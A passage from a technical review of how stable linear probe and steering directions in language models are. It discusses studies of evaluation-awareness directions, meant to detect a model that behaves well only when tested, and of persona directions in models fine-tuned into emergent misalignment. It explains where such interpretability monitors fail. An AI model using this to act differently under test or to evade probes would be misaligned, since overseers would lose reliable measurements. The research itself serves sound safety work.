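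The researchers tested this on Llama-2-7B by predicting people's birth years from the activation at the last token of their names. They used 8,000 prompts, and each activation had 4,096 coordinates. They compared a probe with no penalty to one with a ridge penalty, as in the formula above. As a reference, they used a direction trained to change the model's answer rather than to predict the year. The errors in the table are mean squared errors divided by the variance in birth year, and they come from a separate fit to 80% of the prompts.

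| Probe | Error on training prompts | Error on new prompts | Variance along the direction | Angle to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Ridge penalty | 0.27 | 0.28 | 3.83 | 26.3° |

The two probes were fit to the same activations and birth years, but their directions are at least 58° apart, as the last column shows. Most directions carried no detectable information about birth year. Emneby and colleagues used half the prompts to find the principal components and the other half to measure each component's covariance with birth year. For 3,976 of the 4,096 components, the covariance was within three standard errors of zero. An unpenalized probe still assigns a weight to every component.

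Here the jump from 0.05 to 0.38 on new prompts reveals the problem, but held-out error does not always do so. The researchers also studied a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. On held-out sequences, the unpenalized probe's error was less than a tenth of the ridge probe's (0.0004 against 0.005). They also fitted a probe to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, which eliminated sampling noise. In that probe, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the squared weight, and changing the activations along it had almost no effect on the network's output. Such a probe would be accurate and perfectly repeatable, but its direction would be nearly meaningless as a description of what the network uses.

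A heavy penalty stabilizes a probe's direction partly by turning it into a difference of means, so the probe loses the accuracy it gained by canceling shared noise. Emneby and colleagues found that an intermediate penalty worked best when they judged probes by their effect on the model's output. Choosing the penalty by held-out accuracy, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did, doesn't directly select for stable weights.

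The theory covers only regression probes, and the authors leave logistic probes to later work. The curvature argument for logistic regression suggests that logistic probes behave similarly, but the size of the effect may differ.

### When the seed matters

Whether the probe seed affects the direction depends mainly on the shape of the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. A loss is strictly convex if, for any two different weight vectors, the loss halfway between them is lower than the average of their losses. Such a loss can't have two different minima, because the point halfway between them would be lower still. Logistic regression with a ridge penalty has a strictly convex loss, so it has only one solution.

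The seed can then affect the result only through how the data are divided, the order of the minibatches (the small groups of examples used for each update) or early stopping. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained on all examples at once until no coordinate of the gradient exceeded one millionth, so the differences among their five versions come almost entirely from the data and the chosen penalties. A weaker penalty requires a stricter stopping rule. For a penalty of (α/2)‖w‖², the distance to the optimum is at most the length of the gradient divided by α, so a weakly penalized probe may still be far from its optimum when the gradient is very small.

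The guarantee doesn't hold without a penalty. If some weight vector separates the classes perfectly, making it longer always lowers the logistic loss, so no optimum exists and the result depends on when training stops. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, ordinary gradient descent also never changes the part of the weight vector at right angles to all the training activations, so that part keeps any random values it started with. Both conditions may have applied to Reblitz-Richardson's unpenalized moral-judgment probes, which were each trained on only 64 sentences. If so, the directions could have depended on the random seed, which was not fixed.

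In *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) measured how much a linear probe that separates photographs from AI-generated images changed with the random seed. They trained it on activations from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using minibatches of 64 and stopping when the validation loss had not improved for five passes. Across five seeds, the mean AUROC was 0.921 and the covariance-weighted cosine between refits was 0.989, so the scores were almost the same for every seed. The set of images with the most extreme scores still changed more than the direction did. The weight vectors themselves may have agreed less than this cosine suggests, because it gives little weight to coordinates that barely vary.

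Willi and colleagues also trained a version with two linear layers, which first computes eight intermediate values and then combines them into one score. With no nonlinearity in between, the two layers multiply out to a single weight vector, which was also stable, at 0.963. But the eight intermediate axes were unstable, with a mean absolute cosine of only 0.289 between refits, even after matching the axes as closely as possible. They can vary because many pairs of layers have the same product, just as 6 is both 2 × 3 and 1 × 6. An extra term in the loss pushed the activation vectors of the eight values toward being perpendicular, but rotating equally long perpendicular vectors leaves them perpendicular, so this term does not single out one set of axes either.

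*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2023) introduced an earlier example of a seed-dependent probe, contrast-consistent search. It looks for a truth direction without labels, using pairs made of a statement and its negation. The loss is low when the probe's probabilities for the two add up to 1 and one of them is close to 0. A probe that gets every statement wrong can have as low a loss as one that gets every statement right, so a weight vector and its reverse can both be good solutions. The zero vector, halfway between them, gives every statement a probability of 0.5 and has a higher loss than either. The loss is therefore not convex, and different starting points can lead to different directions. Burns and colleagues ran the search from several random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss. This selection needs no labels, but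 it does not ensure that the direction found represents truth.

Attention probes are a newer, non-convex design that learns which tokens to rely on together with the weights for classifying them. Bajwa and Poesio trained theirs on all examples at once for a fixed 200 passes, so the seed could affect only the starting values. They trained with three seeds, then averaged the scores for detection and the weight vectors for steering. Averaging reduces the variation from the starting values but not the sampling error, because all three runs used the same examples.

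## How much does the direction depend on the prompts chosen?

Redrawing the examples or refitting the probe doesn't change the wording that expresses the contrast. To estimate a direction for "this is a test", a researcher has to write one prompt that announces a test and another that describes ordinary use, and many wordings would fit. If both halves of a split-half comparison use the same wording, the wording's effect on the direction counts as signal.

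### Thirty-six versions of one contrast

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) varied only the wording of prompts used to estimate a direction for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers want to detect this because test results would be misleading if a model behaved well only during tests. Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation, such as a benchmark or a monitored trial, and six that describe ordinary deployment, such as a private chat or an agent midway through a user's job. Each of the 36 pairs of evaluation and deployment framings used the same task texts. Noël computed a difference of means for each pair in ten open models from four families.

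When two directions were estimated from the same framing pair but separate halves of the tasks, their cosine averaged 0.9995. When they came from different framing pairs, it averaged 0.3749, an angle of about 68°.

The split-half agreement is nearly perfect because every task appears under both framings, so whatever the model computes about the task itself largely cancels. The direction from a single task had a cosine of 0.9925 with the full-set direction, and adding more tasks would not bring the directions from different framing pairs any closer together. Activations from the last token alone gave similar figures, 0.9835 within a framing pair and 0.3520 between pairs, so the results are unlikely to come from long framings getting too much weight when activations are averaged over all tokens.

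Other ways of building the contrast give different results. Noël also examined a set of prompts whose questions vary in wording, which Archit Manek had released with an earlier study of evaluation awareness. The direction from a single question had a cosine of only 0.138 with the direction from the full set, although directions from separate halves of the set had a cosine of 0.931 with each other.

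Noël then split the variance of the directions into parts. On average, 27.3% was common to all framing pairs, 39.9% was specific to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing. If these parts are orthogonal, the cosine between two directions is the sum of the shares they have in common.

| What two framing pairs have in common | Expected cosine | Such comparisons for each framing pair |
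|---|---|---|
| The evaluation framing | 0.67 | 5 |
| The deployment framing | 0.59 | 5 |
| Neither framing | 0.27 | 25 |

The average over all 35 comparisons is 0.375, which matches the measured 0.3749. The measured figure therefore seems to include many pairs that share one framing. Two researchers who each wrote both framings should expect a cosine of about 0.27 between their directions, or an angle of 74°.

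The same shares indicate how much averaging would help. If the framings are a random sample from some larger population, then averaging over k framings of each kind divides the specific parts by k, and the reliability becomes

r = 0.273 / (0.273 + 0.714/k).

Using all six framings of each kind would give a reliability of about 0.70, and reaching 0.90 would take about 24 of each kind. This calculation extends Noël's by applying the Spearman–Brown formula to framings instead of contrast pairs.

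### The effect on a trend with model size

Researchers have used such directions to study whether larger models are more aware of being tested. They usually project held-out texts onto the direction at every layer, compute the AUROC for each layer, and record the largest distance from 0.5. Noël reports that Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues found that this score rises with model size, while Manek found that it falls.

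Noël computed the score for four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the results for three deployment framings. Each is contrasted with the same evaluation framing, in which human supervisors watch a trial live.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
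| A model behind a production API | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Over all 36 framing pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

With only four models, a correlation can easily be extreme, and one unusual model can determine its sign. The negative trend in the bottom row comes entirely from the smallest model. To check whether the trends were noise, Noël split the 400 test texts in half and computed each framing pair's slope on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after correction for the size of the full test set. The slopes are therefore reproducible across these texts for these four models, but four other models of the same sizes might give different slopes.

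Among the test texts, those labeled "testing" are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while those labeled "deployment" are real user requests. A classifier using only word counts separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, so any direction related to format will separate them to some extent. Noël applied the coin-toss control described earlier to Manek's prompts. The resulting meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores across the four Qwen2.5 models and two prompt layouts.

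### Facets and variance components

Noël analyzes the scores with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on psychological measurement. The theory divides measurement error by source, rather than treating it as a single quantity as classical test theory does, so a researcher can see which part of the procedure to repeat.

Consider an essay exam. The students are the objects of measurement, since the exam is meant to tell them apart. The essay question and the examiner are facets, conditions that could have been different without changing what the exam is for. In Noël's study, the models are the objects of measurement, and the framing pair and the test items are facets. In a crossed design, every model meets every framing pair and every item, and each score can be written as

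score = overall mean + model + framing + item + (model × framing) + (model × item) + (framing × item) + remainder.

Every term after the overall mean averages zero and has its own variance, called a variance component.

The terms with a multiplication sign are interactions. Suppose models A and B score 0.30 and 0.20 under one framing. If another framing gives 0.20 and 0.10, both scores fall by 0.10 and A still leads. This framing effect doesn't matter for ranking the models. If the other framing gives 0.15 and 0.25 instead, the order reverses. This interaction between model and framing makes any ranking from a single framing unreliable.

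The generalizability coefficient for ranking models is the share of the relevant variance that is due to the models themselves. For an average over k framing pairs and n blocks of items,

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mf/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_e/(kn)),

where m stands for model, f for framing, i for item and e for the remainder. With only one facet, this becomes the Spearman–Brown formula. The coefficient is approximately the correlation to expect between two sets of model scores if a second researcher repeated the study with new framings and new items.

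### Why more test items hardly help

Noël estimated a coefficient of 0.018 for the usual design, which has one framing pair. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. These three values are enough to calculate how large each source of variance is relative to the variance between models.

| Source of variance in a model's score | Size, with variance between models set to 1 | What reduces it |
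|---|---|---|
| Model × framing | about 47 | More framings |
| Model × item, over the whole test set | about 0.85 | More items |
| Remainder | about 7 | More of either |

The coefficient for the usual design is 1/(1 + 47 + 0.85 + 7), or 0.018. Unlimited items would remove the 0.85 and the 7, raising the coefficient to 1/48, or 0.021. Unlimited framings would remove the 47 and the 7, raising it to 1/1.85, or 0.54. The coefficient would approach 1 only if both framings and items increased.

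A simpler calculation, Kendall's W, leads to the same conclusion. It measures how well several rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.066 for the rankings of the four models under the 36 framing pairs. The median was 0.740 in simulated studies with the same number of models and framing pairs in which the models really differed.

Noël estimates that about nine framing pairs would give a coefficient of 0.80, but only if the models differ as much as their published scores do. The published scores spanned 0.102, whereas scores averaged over the 36 framing pairs spanned 0.023. If framing effects widened the published range, nine pairs would be too few. With the measured variance between models, the coefficient would stay below 0.80 on the current test set however many framings were used.

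The 36 framing pairs also provide less evidence than 36 independent pairs would, because they combine only twelve texts. Treating them as independent gives a coefficient of 0.629 for their average, whereas the correct crossed analysis gives 0.257. Entering the two kinds of framing separately in the formula raises the requirement from nine framing pairs to 56 evaluation framings.

When Noël added details of the procedure as another facet, they accounted for more of the variation than framing did. Published descriptions often leave out which layers count, which tokens enter the average and how line breaks are encoded. Differences among twelve versions of the procedure, all compatible with the published description, accounted for 27.5% of the total variance. During the project, a change in line endings alone reversed the sign of one main result.

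These coefficients describe the reliability of a model's score, not of the direction. The score is the direction's best classification result at any layer, so two quite different directions can receive the same score. The evidence about the directions themselves comes from the cosine of 0.3749 and the shares behind it.

### Were the framings too diverse?

Noël may have created the variation by writing unusually diverse framings. Noël replies that the correlations published by Chaudhary and colleagues and by Manek both fall within the range of the 36, which runs from −0.988 to +0.939. This is weak evidence, because a range that wide would contain almost any published correlation. It shows that framing could have produced the disagreement between the two studies, but not that it did. The studies also used mostly different models, and two of Manek's released score files appear to have swapped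 axes, which affects the sign of the trend.

The framings differ in more than whether a test is taking place. The private-chat framing promises that nobody is recording or reviewing the conversation, so contrasting it with a supervised trial also involves privacy. The agent framing describes a job with many steps, so the same contrast also involves the type of work. Noël acknowledges that the size of the framing effect is specific to this set, and framings written to differ only in the presence of a test would presumably agree better. But all twelve fit the usual description of the method, which gives no rule for choosing among them.

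The small number of models is a more serious problem for the coefficients. Four models give only three degrees of freedom for estimating how much models differ, so the coefficient of 0.018 is very uncertain. Noël repeated the experiment with two other model families. The coefficients below come from a slightly different calculation, which gives 0.012 instead of 0.018 for Qwen2.5.

| Model family | Sizes | Range of correlations with log size | Share positive | Variance due to the model | Coefficient |
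|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

In all three families, the interaction between model and framing was larger than the variance between models, and the correlation could be positive or negative depending on the framing pair. The exact values differ between families. In OLMo-2, five of the six framing pairs gave a positive trend, so a researcher who chose a pair at random would usually find a positive trend.

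A coefficient also depends on how different the models are. In a separate analysis of seven models from three families, the coefficient for comparing families with one framing pair was 0.00002. Adding three SmolLM2 models raised it to 0.640. Noël rejects the higher figure because the three added models are all smaller than 2 billion parameters, so the analysis could not separate the effect of family from that of size. The findings about the directions themselves are better supported, because the cosines come from all ten models and vary little. In the SmolLM2 models, the average cosine between different framing pairs was 0.3818.

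### Why five story formats gave nearly the same vector

Scherbakov and colleagues, by contrast, seem to have found that the direction depends little on the prompt template. They presented the same stories in five ways: alone, after a description of the contrast, as a user's message, as an assistant's reply to a request for a story, and as a reply to a request that described the contrast. Averaged over the 1,036 concepts, the cosines between vectors from different templates ranged from 0.918 to 0.972 in Qwen3-8B, and from 0.897 to 0.983 across three model families. Some of these comparisons also changed the model, because the two templates without a chat layout used the base version and the others used the instruction-tuned version.

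Scherbakov and colleagues averaged activations over the story tokens only, and put the same template around both stories in a pair. Even the templates that describe the contrast name both sides of it, so their text is the same for the concept and its opposite. Subtracting one side's activations from the other's therefore removes whatever a template adds to every story's activations. The template can affect the direction only by changing how the model represents the difference between the two stories.

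Noël's design reverses these roles. The task text is the same on both sides, so it cancels, leaving the difference between the framings. The template comparison is therefore closer to Noël's comparison between halves of the tasks, which gave 0.9995. Changing the stories is a closer counterpart to changing Noël's framings. A vector from stories in one language had a median cosine of about 0.95 with a vector from the other four languages. The figure for genre was about 0.92, compared with 0.87 for the change of writing model described earlier. Under the noise model, sampling error accounts for only about 0.02 of the genre figure's shortfall from 1.

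Even these comparisons keep the definition of the concept fixed, because every story for a concept followed the same short description of the contrast. A more direct test would be to write several descriptions of "honesty against deception" and generate a set of stories from each.

Templates most affected concepts about how a model produces or presents an answer, such as verbosity, stating assumptions and mentioning its own training. They least affected emotional and moral contrasts, such as comforting versus tormenting. The ranking of concepts by sensitivity to the template was similar in all three model families, with a rank correlation of 0.83. This sensitivity was almost unrelated to how many stories a concept's direction needed to converge, with rank correlations of at most 0.13 in absolute value. A direction that converges quickly may therefore still depend on the template, so researchers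 need to measure convergence and template sensitivity separately.

### The token that supplies the activation

Changing a prompt can also change what the model is computing at the token where the researcher records the activation. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of prompting Llama-2-7b-Chat on the 36 datasets used in Braun's thesis. They combined three optional elements: an answer appended to the question, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. They recorded the activation at the answer token if an answer was appended, and otherwise at the last token of the question, just before the model would answer.

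Steering vectors from different prompt types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, even though the underlying questions were the same.

| Prompt types compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| An appended answer combined with an instruction, examples or both | 0.61–0.86 |
| All types with an appended answer | 0.25–0.86 |
| All types without an appended answer | 0.32–0.44 |

The lowest value, 0.07, falls outside all these ranges, so it must come from comparing a prompt type that has an appended answer with one that doesn't. Braun and colleagues suggest that choosing an answer and continuing after it require different computations. The contrast also changes, because the two sides differ only in the answer when the prompts have just an appended answer, but differ in what the model has to do when they have just an instruction.

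Sampling noise is too small to explain these differences. Each vector came from 250 samples, and with 200 to 500 samples, two vectors of the same prompt type had a cosine above 0.99. Overlap between the samples may have raised that figure, but the earlier estimate for independent sets of 250 was about 0.91 even for one of the slower datasets. With 5 to 30 samples, noise hid the differences between prompt types.

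All seven prompt types nevertheless had similar average steering effects. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that their effects were strongly correlated across datasets, often above 0.8, but that correlations across individual questions varied much more.

A full stop can have a similar effect. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) recorded the activation at the last token of paired statements such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." With the full stop, the last token is the same in both statements, so any difference between the activations must come from earlier in the sentence. Without it, the last token is part of the answer, so the difference reflects both the truth of the statements and the identity of their final words.

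Truth directions estimated with and without the full stop had a cosine of 0.474, or an angle of 62°. These directions were first principal components of the uncentred pair differences, not differences of means. Vicidomini found evidence of the word-identity problem in the embedding layer, before the model has processed any context. With the full stop, a direction in that layer can only classify at chance, but without it the average AUROC over six models was slightly higher, at 0.534.

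Vicidomini also estimated separate truth directions for categories of fact, such as people's native languages and the continents of places, and computed the cosines between them. The cosines from the two sentence formats had a correlation of 0.775, so some of the structure remained when the format changed. Comparisons between categories within one format may therefore be more reproducible than any single direction.

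### Speakers, categories and negation

When the examples are spoken, the direction can also depend on the speaker. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* used 800 recordings of each emotion, but from only ten speakers. As described earlier, the comparison across speakers barely separated anger from surprise. Happiness was no more distinct, with a cosine of 0.60 between happiness directions from different speakers and 0.59 between happiness and surprise. A classifier tested on new speakers could still distinguish the emotions from the model's activations, identifying anger, happiness and surprise with an accuracy of 0.68, compared with 0.33 by chance.

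The directions are similar partly because each one is the difference between emotional speech and neutral speech. Angry, happy and surprised speech is more excited than neutral speech, so all three directions include excitement. Contrasting anger with happiness would remove much of that excitement, but the resulting direction would no longer represent anger as opposed to neutral speech.

A mixture of prompts can also produce a direction that mostly represents one part of the mixture. Vicidomini pooled eight categories of fact in a Qwen model and computed a single truth direction, which had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction for one category, continents. The first principal component mostly reflects the pairs with the largest and most consistent differences, so including eight categories did not ensure that all eight contributed. A difference of means gives each category the same weight if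 each has the same number of pairs, but categories with larger differences still contribute more to the direction.

Negation has an even larger effect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini computed one truth direction from affirmative statements and another from negated ones, such as "The Sun is not a planet." The cosine between the two directions was −0.415. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where it ranked most false statements above true ones. Presumably this direction partly represents whether the last word fits the subject, which makes an affirmative statement true and a negated one false. A direction that combined the two had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements. A researcher who used only affirmative statements could have measured high split-half agreement and accuracy without discovering the reversal.

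## Does the same direction appear when the model is trained again?

Changing the examples or the wording leaves the network fixed. But the network itself depends partly on random choices, because the training seed sets the order of the training examples and any weights that start out random. If a direction reflects how models represent a concept, and not just how one particular network does, a similar direction should appear when researchers train the model again with a different seed.

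Researchers can fine-tune again from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights) and compare the resulting directions by cosine similarity. They can also pretrain again from new random weights, but this takes far more compute and produces a network with different coordinates.

### Shared and unshared coordinates

Two networks can have the same outputs but represent a concept along different directions. Suppose one part of a network computes an activation h = Ax and the next part computes Bh. For any rotation matrix Q, replacing A with QA and B with BQᵀ doesn't change the result, because QᵀQ = I and so BQᵀQAx = BAx. But a concept that lies along v in the original network lies along Qv in the new one.

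Real networks contain steps that rule out some rotations, but there is still no reason to expect two training runs that start from different random weights to produce the same axes. If the second model's axes are a random rotation Q of the first's, a direction v in the first model corresponds to Qv in the second, and the cosine between v and Qv is typically no larger than between two random vectors. So a cosine near zero between directions from two separately pretrained models is not evidence that the models represent the concept differently.

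Fine-tuning starts from a network whose axes are already established. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) note in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* that this preserves the base model's axes. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so it's worth checking that the base and fine-tuned models still have similar activations on the same neutral text.

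### Fitting a map on neutral text

When two models have different axes, researchers can run the same neutral texts through both and fit a map from one model's activations to the other's. Orthogonal Procrustes restricts this map to a rotation or reflection. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the activations of models A and B on text i, after subtracting each model's mean. The method finds the orthogonal matrix Q that minimizes Σ‖bᵢ − Qaᵢ‖². It computes C = Σ bᵢaᵢᵀ, factors it as C = USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S only stretches, and then drops S to get Q = UVᵀ.

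Here is an example with two coordinates and three texts.

| Neutral text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |

The rows of C are (0, −2) and (6, 0). The rows of Q are (0, −1) and (1, 0), so Q rotates vectors by a quarter turn. Suppose a researcher estimates an honesty direction of (0.8, 0.6) in model A and (−0.6, 0.8) in model B. Their raw cosine is 0, but Q maps (0.8, 0.6) to (−0.6, 0.8), so the cosine after mapping is 1.

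The texts used to fit the map between the two models need to be neutral. A flexible map fitted on honest and deceptive examples could learn to match one model's honesty direction to the other's, and the fitting itself would then produce part of the agreement.

*Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of transferring labelled features from one language model to others, and reports that Procrustes did best at finding matching features and at steering. Ridge regression is a common alternative that also allows stretching. It requires fitting many numbers, about 16.8 million for a map between two 4,096-dimensional spaces.

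### What a map preserves

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) fitted ridge maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B using 12,800 neutral texts. It then transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment between every pair of models, twelve transfers in all.

Steering vectors and probes transfer between models by different rules. A steering vector δ is a shift in activations, so a map M from the source model to the target turns it into Mδ. A probe with weights w computes a score from an activation, so a reverse map M′ must first take the target model's activation h back to the source model's space. The score w·(M′h) equals (M′ᵀw)·h, so the transferred weights are M′ᵀw. The two rules agree when M is a rotation and M′ is its inverse, but they can differ greatly for ridge maps. Probes transferred into Gemma with the probe rule kept 86–91%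 of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes, compared with −10% to 17% with the steering-vector rule.

Across all twelve transfers, the transferred probes had 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. The transferred differences of means had 44–93% of the steering effect of the target model's own differences of means. In ten transfers, the cosine between the two differences of means was 0.53–0.81. In the other two, which transferred sentiment directions into Gemma, the cosines were −0.17 and −0.02, yet the transferred vectors still had about 70% of the steering effect of Gemma's own.

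The low cosines in those two cases seem to result mostly from a poor estimate of Gemma's own direction. Its difference of means classified reviews with an AUROC of only 0.63, so it probably pointed mostly along directions unrelated to sentiment. The low cosines are therefore weak evidence that the models differ. When Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the directions in both models for the spread within each class, the cosines rose as high as 0.50 from Llama and 0.64 from Qwen.

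A high cosine also has to be compared with a baseline. The researchers shuffled the source model's labels, recomputed the difference of means and mapped it. The 95th percentile of the resulting cosines ranged from 0.12 to 0.66, depending on the transfer. A cosine of 0.6 can therefore be strong evidence for one pair of models but within the range that shuffled labels produce for another.

### How map error lowers agreement

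The maps accounted for 48–70% of the variance in new neutral text, but only 13–47% in the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Some of the lost agreement may therefore come from the maps and not the models. If the errors are unrelated to one another, the expected cosine after mapping is roughly

cos(true directions) × m × √(r₁r₂),

where √(r₁r₂) is the loss from sampling noise, as before, and m is the cosine between the mapped direction and where a perfect map would put it. Suppose the true directions coincide, both reliabilities are 0.90 and m is 0.7. The expected cosine is then 0.63, although the models agree perfectly about the concept.

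The share of variance explained does not give m, because it is measured on single texts, and averaging over many texts cancels part of the map's error. A rough way to estimate m is to divide the concept texts randomly into two groups, compute the difference between the same two groups' average activations in each model, and measure the cosine between the two models' differences after mapping. This estimate may be too high, because random groups differ mostly along high-variance directions, which maps tend to preserve best.

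### Comparing the pattern of cosines

A rotation doesn't change the angle between two vectors, so (Qu)·(Qv) = u·v. Researchers can therefore compare two models without a map between them. They estimate the same k directions in each model, compute the k(k − 1)/2 cosines between pairs of directions, and correlate the two lists. For example, directions for honesty, politeness and confidence might have cosines of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1 in one model and 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 in another. The patterns are similar even though the models may have completely different axes.

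The method assumes that the models differ by little more than a rotation. Stretching some axes changes the angles between directions, sometimes drastically. Drake and Eberstadt computed directions for misaligned behaviour in models fine-tuned on bad financial advice and on advice about extreme sports. The cosine between the two directions was 0.57 for raw activations and 0.04 after whitening, which rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction.

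Similar patterns can also come from the shared prompts rather than the concepts. If the honest and polite texts are both longer than their opposites, the two directions will overlap in every model that represents length. Each direction contributes to k − 1 cosines, so the entries in a list are not independent, and shuffling the concept names in one model gives a better baseline than an ordinary significance test. Even a close match describes only the set as a whole and does not establish that any single direction is reproducible.

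### Four fine-tuning runs on the same data

The clearest evidence about training seeds comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as code with hidden security flaws, may start giving harmful answers on unrelated topics. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on such data and computed a "persona" direction, the difference between the mean activations for misaligned and aligned answers. For the insecure-code data, they re-estimated this direction from four LoRA runs with different seeds.

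| Directions compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Same run, separate halves of the responses, corrected to full size | about 0.98 |
| Insecure code, different training seeds | 0.75–0.84 |
| Insecure code and bad medical advice | 0.27 (0.18–0.30 across code seeds) |
| The other five pairs of datasets | 0.03–0.12 |

The cosines between datasets are whitened, and those between seeds presumably are too, since the researchers treat them as a ceiling for the rest. With a reliability of 0.98, sampling noise alone would lower the cosine between seeds only from 1 to 0.98. Dividing the measured cosines between seeds by 0.98 corrects for this noise and gives 0.77–0.86, so the directions themselves differ between runs by roughly 30° to 40°.

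Error bars based on resampling the responses don't include differences between seeds. Drake and Eberstadt found that these error bars were only a few thousandths wide and chose not to report them because the differences between seeds were larger.

The code and medical directions remain distinct after allowing for variation between seeds. If medical directions varied between runs as much as code directions do, a cosine of 0.27 between the two would correspond to about 0.34 between their averages over many runs. However, the range of 0.18–0.30 comes from re-estimating only the code direction, so it leaves out variation in the medical one.

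The reliability of 0.98 is surprisingly high for directions estimated from 38 to 177 misaligned responses. It implies an n₀ between about 0.8 and 3.6, at or below almost every value measured for contrast pairs. One possible reason is that both halves contain answers to the same questions. The standard evaluation has only eight questions. If two runs misbehave mostly on different ones, their directions will differ by topic as well as by training. Splitting the responses by question would show how much of the apparent seed effect comes from these differences in topic.

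The researchers also tested whether the persona was readable in the base model, before post-training. A classifier separated misaligned from aligned responses there with an AUROC of about 0.89, ranging from 0.84 to 0.93 across the four seeds. With shuffled labels, it performed at chance. This is evidence that the base model already represented the distinction, but a classifier can perform well on every seed even if the directions are fairly different.

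Such comparisons can exclude some runs. In a related experiment, one seed produced too few misaligned responses for Drake and Eberstadt to estimate a direction. Agreement between seeds therefore applies only to runs in which the behaviour appeared often enough to estimate one.

An apparent effect from a single seed can also disappear when more seeds are run. With full fine-tuning, activations moved away from the persona direction in every run. In the first run, they moved further after training on insecure code than on secure code, with a difference in cosine of −0.05. Over four seeds, that difference averaged −0.008, with a spread of 0.032.

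### Seeds that do not retrain the model

Some results depend on a random seed that does not affect training. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code. Subtracting the misalignment direction from Gemma's activations reduced code-like answers to non-coding prompts from 49 to 28 out of 115. To count as specific, the direction had to do more than twice as well as a random vector of equal length. Gemma's direction failed this check with the default seed but passed with three other seeds.

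Those seeds generated the random control vector, while the fine-tuned model stayed the same. The result shows that one random vector is too few for a control, but it doesn't show whether retraining Gemma would give the same direction. Comparing the real effect with the distribution of effects from many random vectors would keep the control from depending on a single draw.

Syed also used ridge maps to transfer directions between the four families. Six of the twelve transfers substantially reduced the number of prompts with code-like answers, by 13 to 46, but all six failed at least one control. Syed fitted the maps on 115 prompts for models with well over a thousand coordinates, so the maps were poorly determined, and the failures are weak evidence that the families represent misalignment differently. Unrelated vectors often worked about as well as the transferred directions, so the reductions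 are equally weak evidence of a shared direction.

### Why fine-tunes of one checkpoint tend to agree

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) compared three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and measured how each one's activations had shifted from the original model's. The three shifts largely shared a direction, with an index of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters.

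The three models agree closely, but the direction did not arise independently in each. Nadaf also gave the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning, the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious, then computed the main directions in which its activations differed. These directions overlapped strongly across four unrelated topics, with a score of 0.513 compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Removing the directions also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the model was trained on, so it may have blocked more than misalignment.

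Fine-tuning seems to have used structure that the checkpoint already contained. The three runs may agree because they started with the same structure, and another pretraining run might have produced a different one. Fine-tuning one checkpoint many times still samples pretraining only once. Agreement between independently pretrained models is stronger evidence because an accident of one run can't explain it, although these models may still agree because they learned from much the same text.

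Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint can also have different directions. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six harmful datasets. The directions for harmful behaviour had raw cosines of 0.65–0.81 among the medical, financial and sports models. The directions for self-assessment, meaning whether a model describes itself as misaligned, had cosines ranging from 0.13 (financial and insecure-code models) to 0.89 (legal and security models). The comparison has only one model per dataset, so it cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the seed. Two runs on the financial data with different seeds would have provided a baseline for the 0.13.

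### Repeating the pretraining

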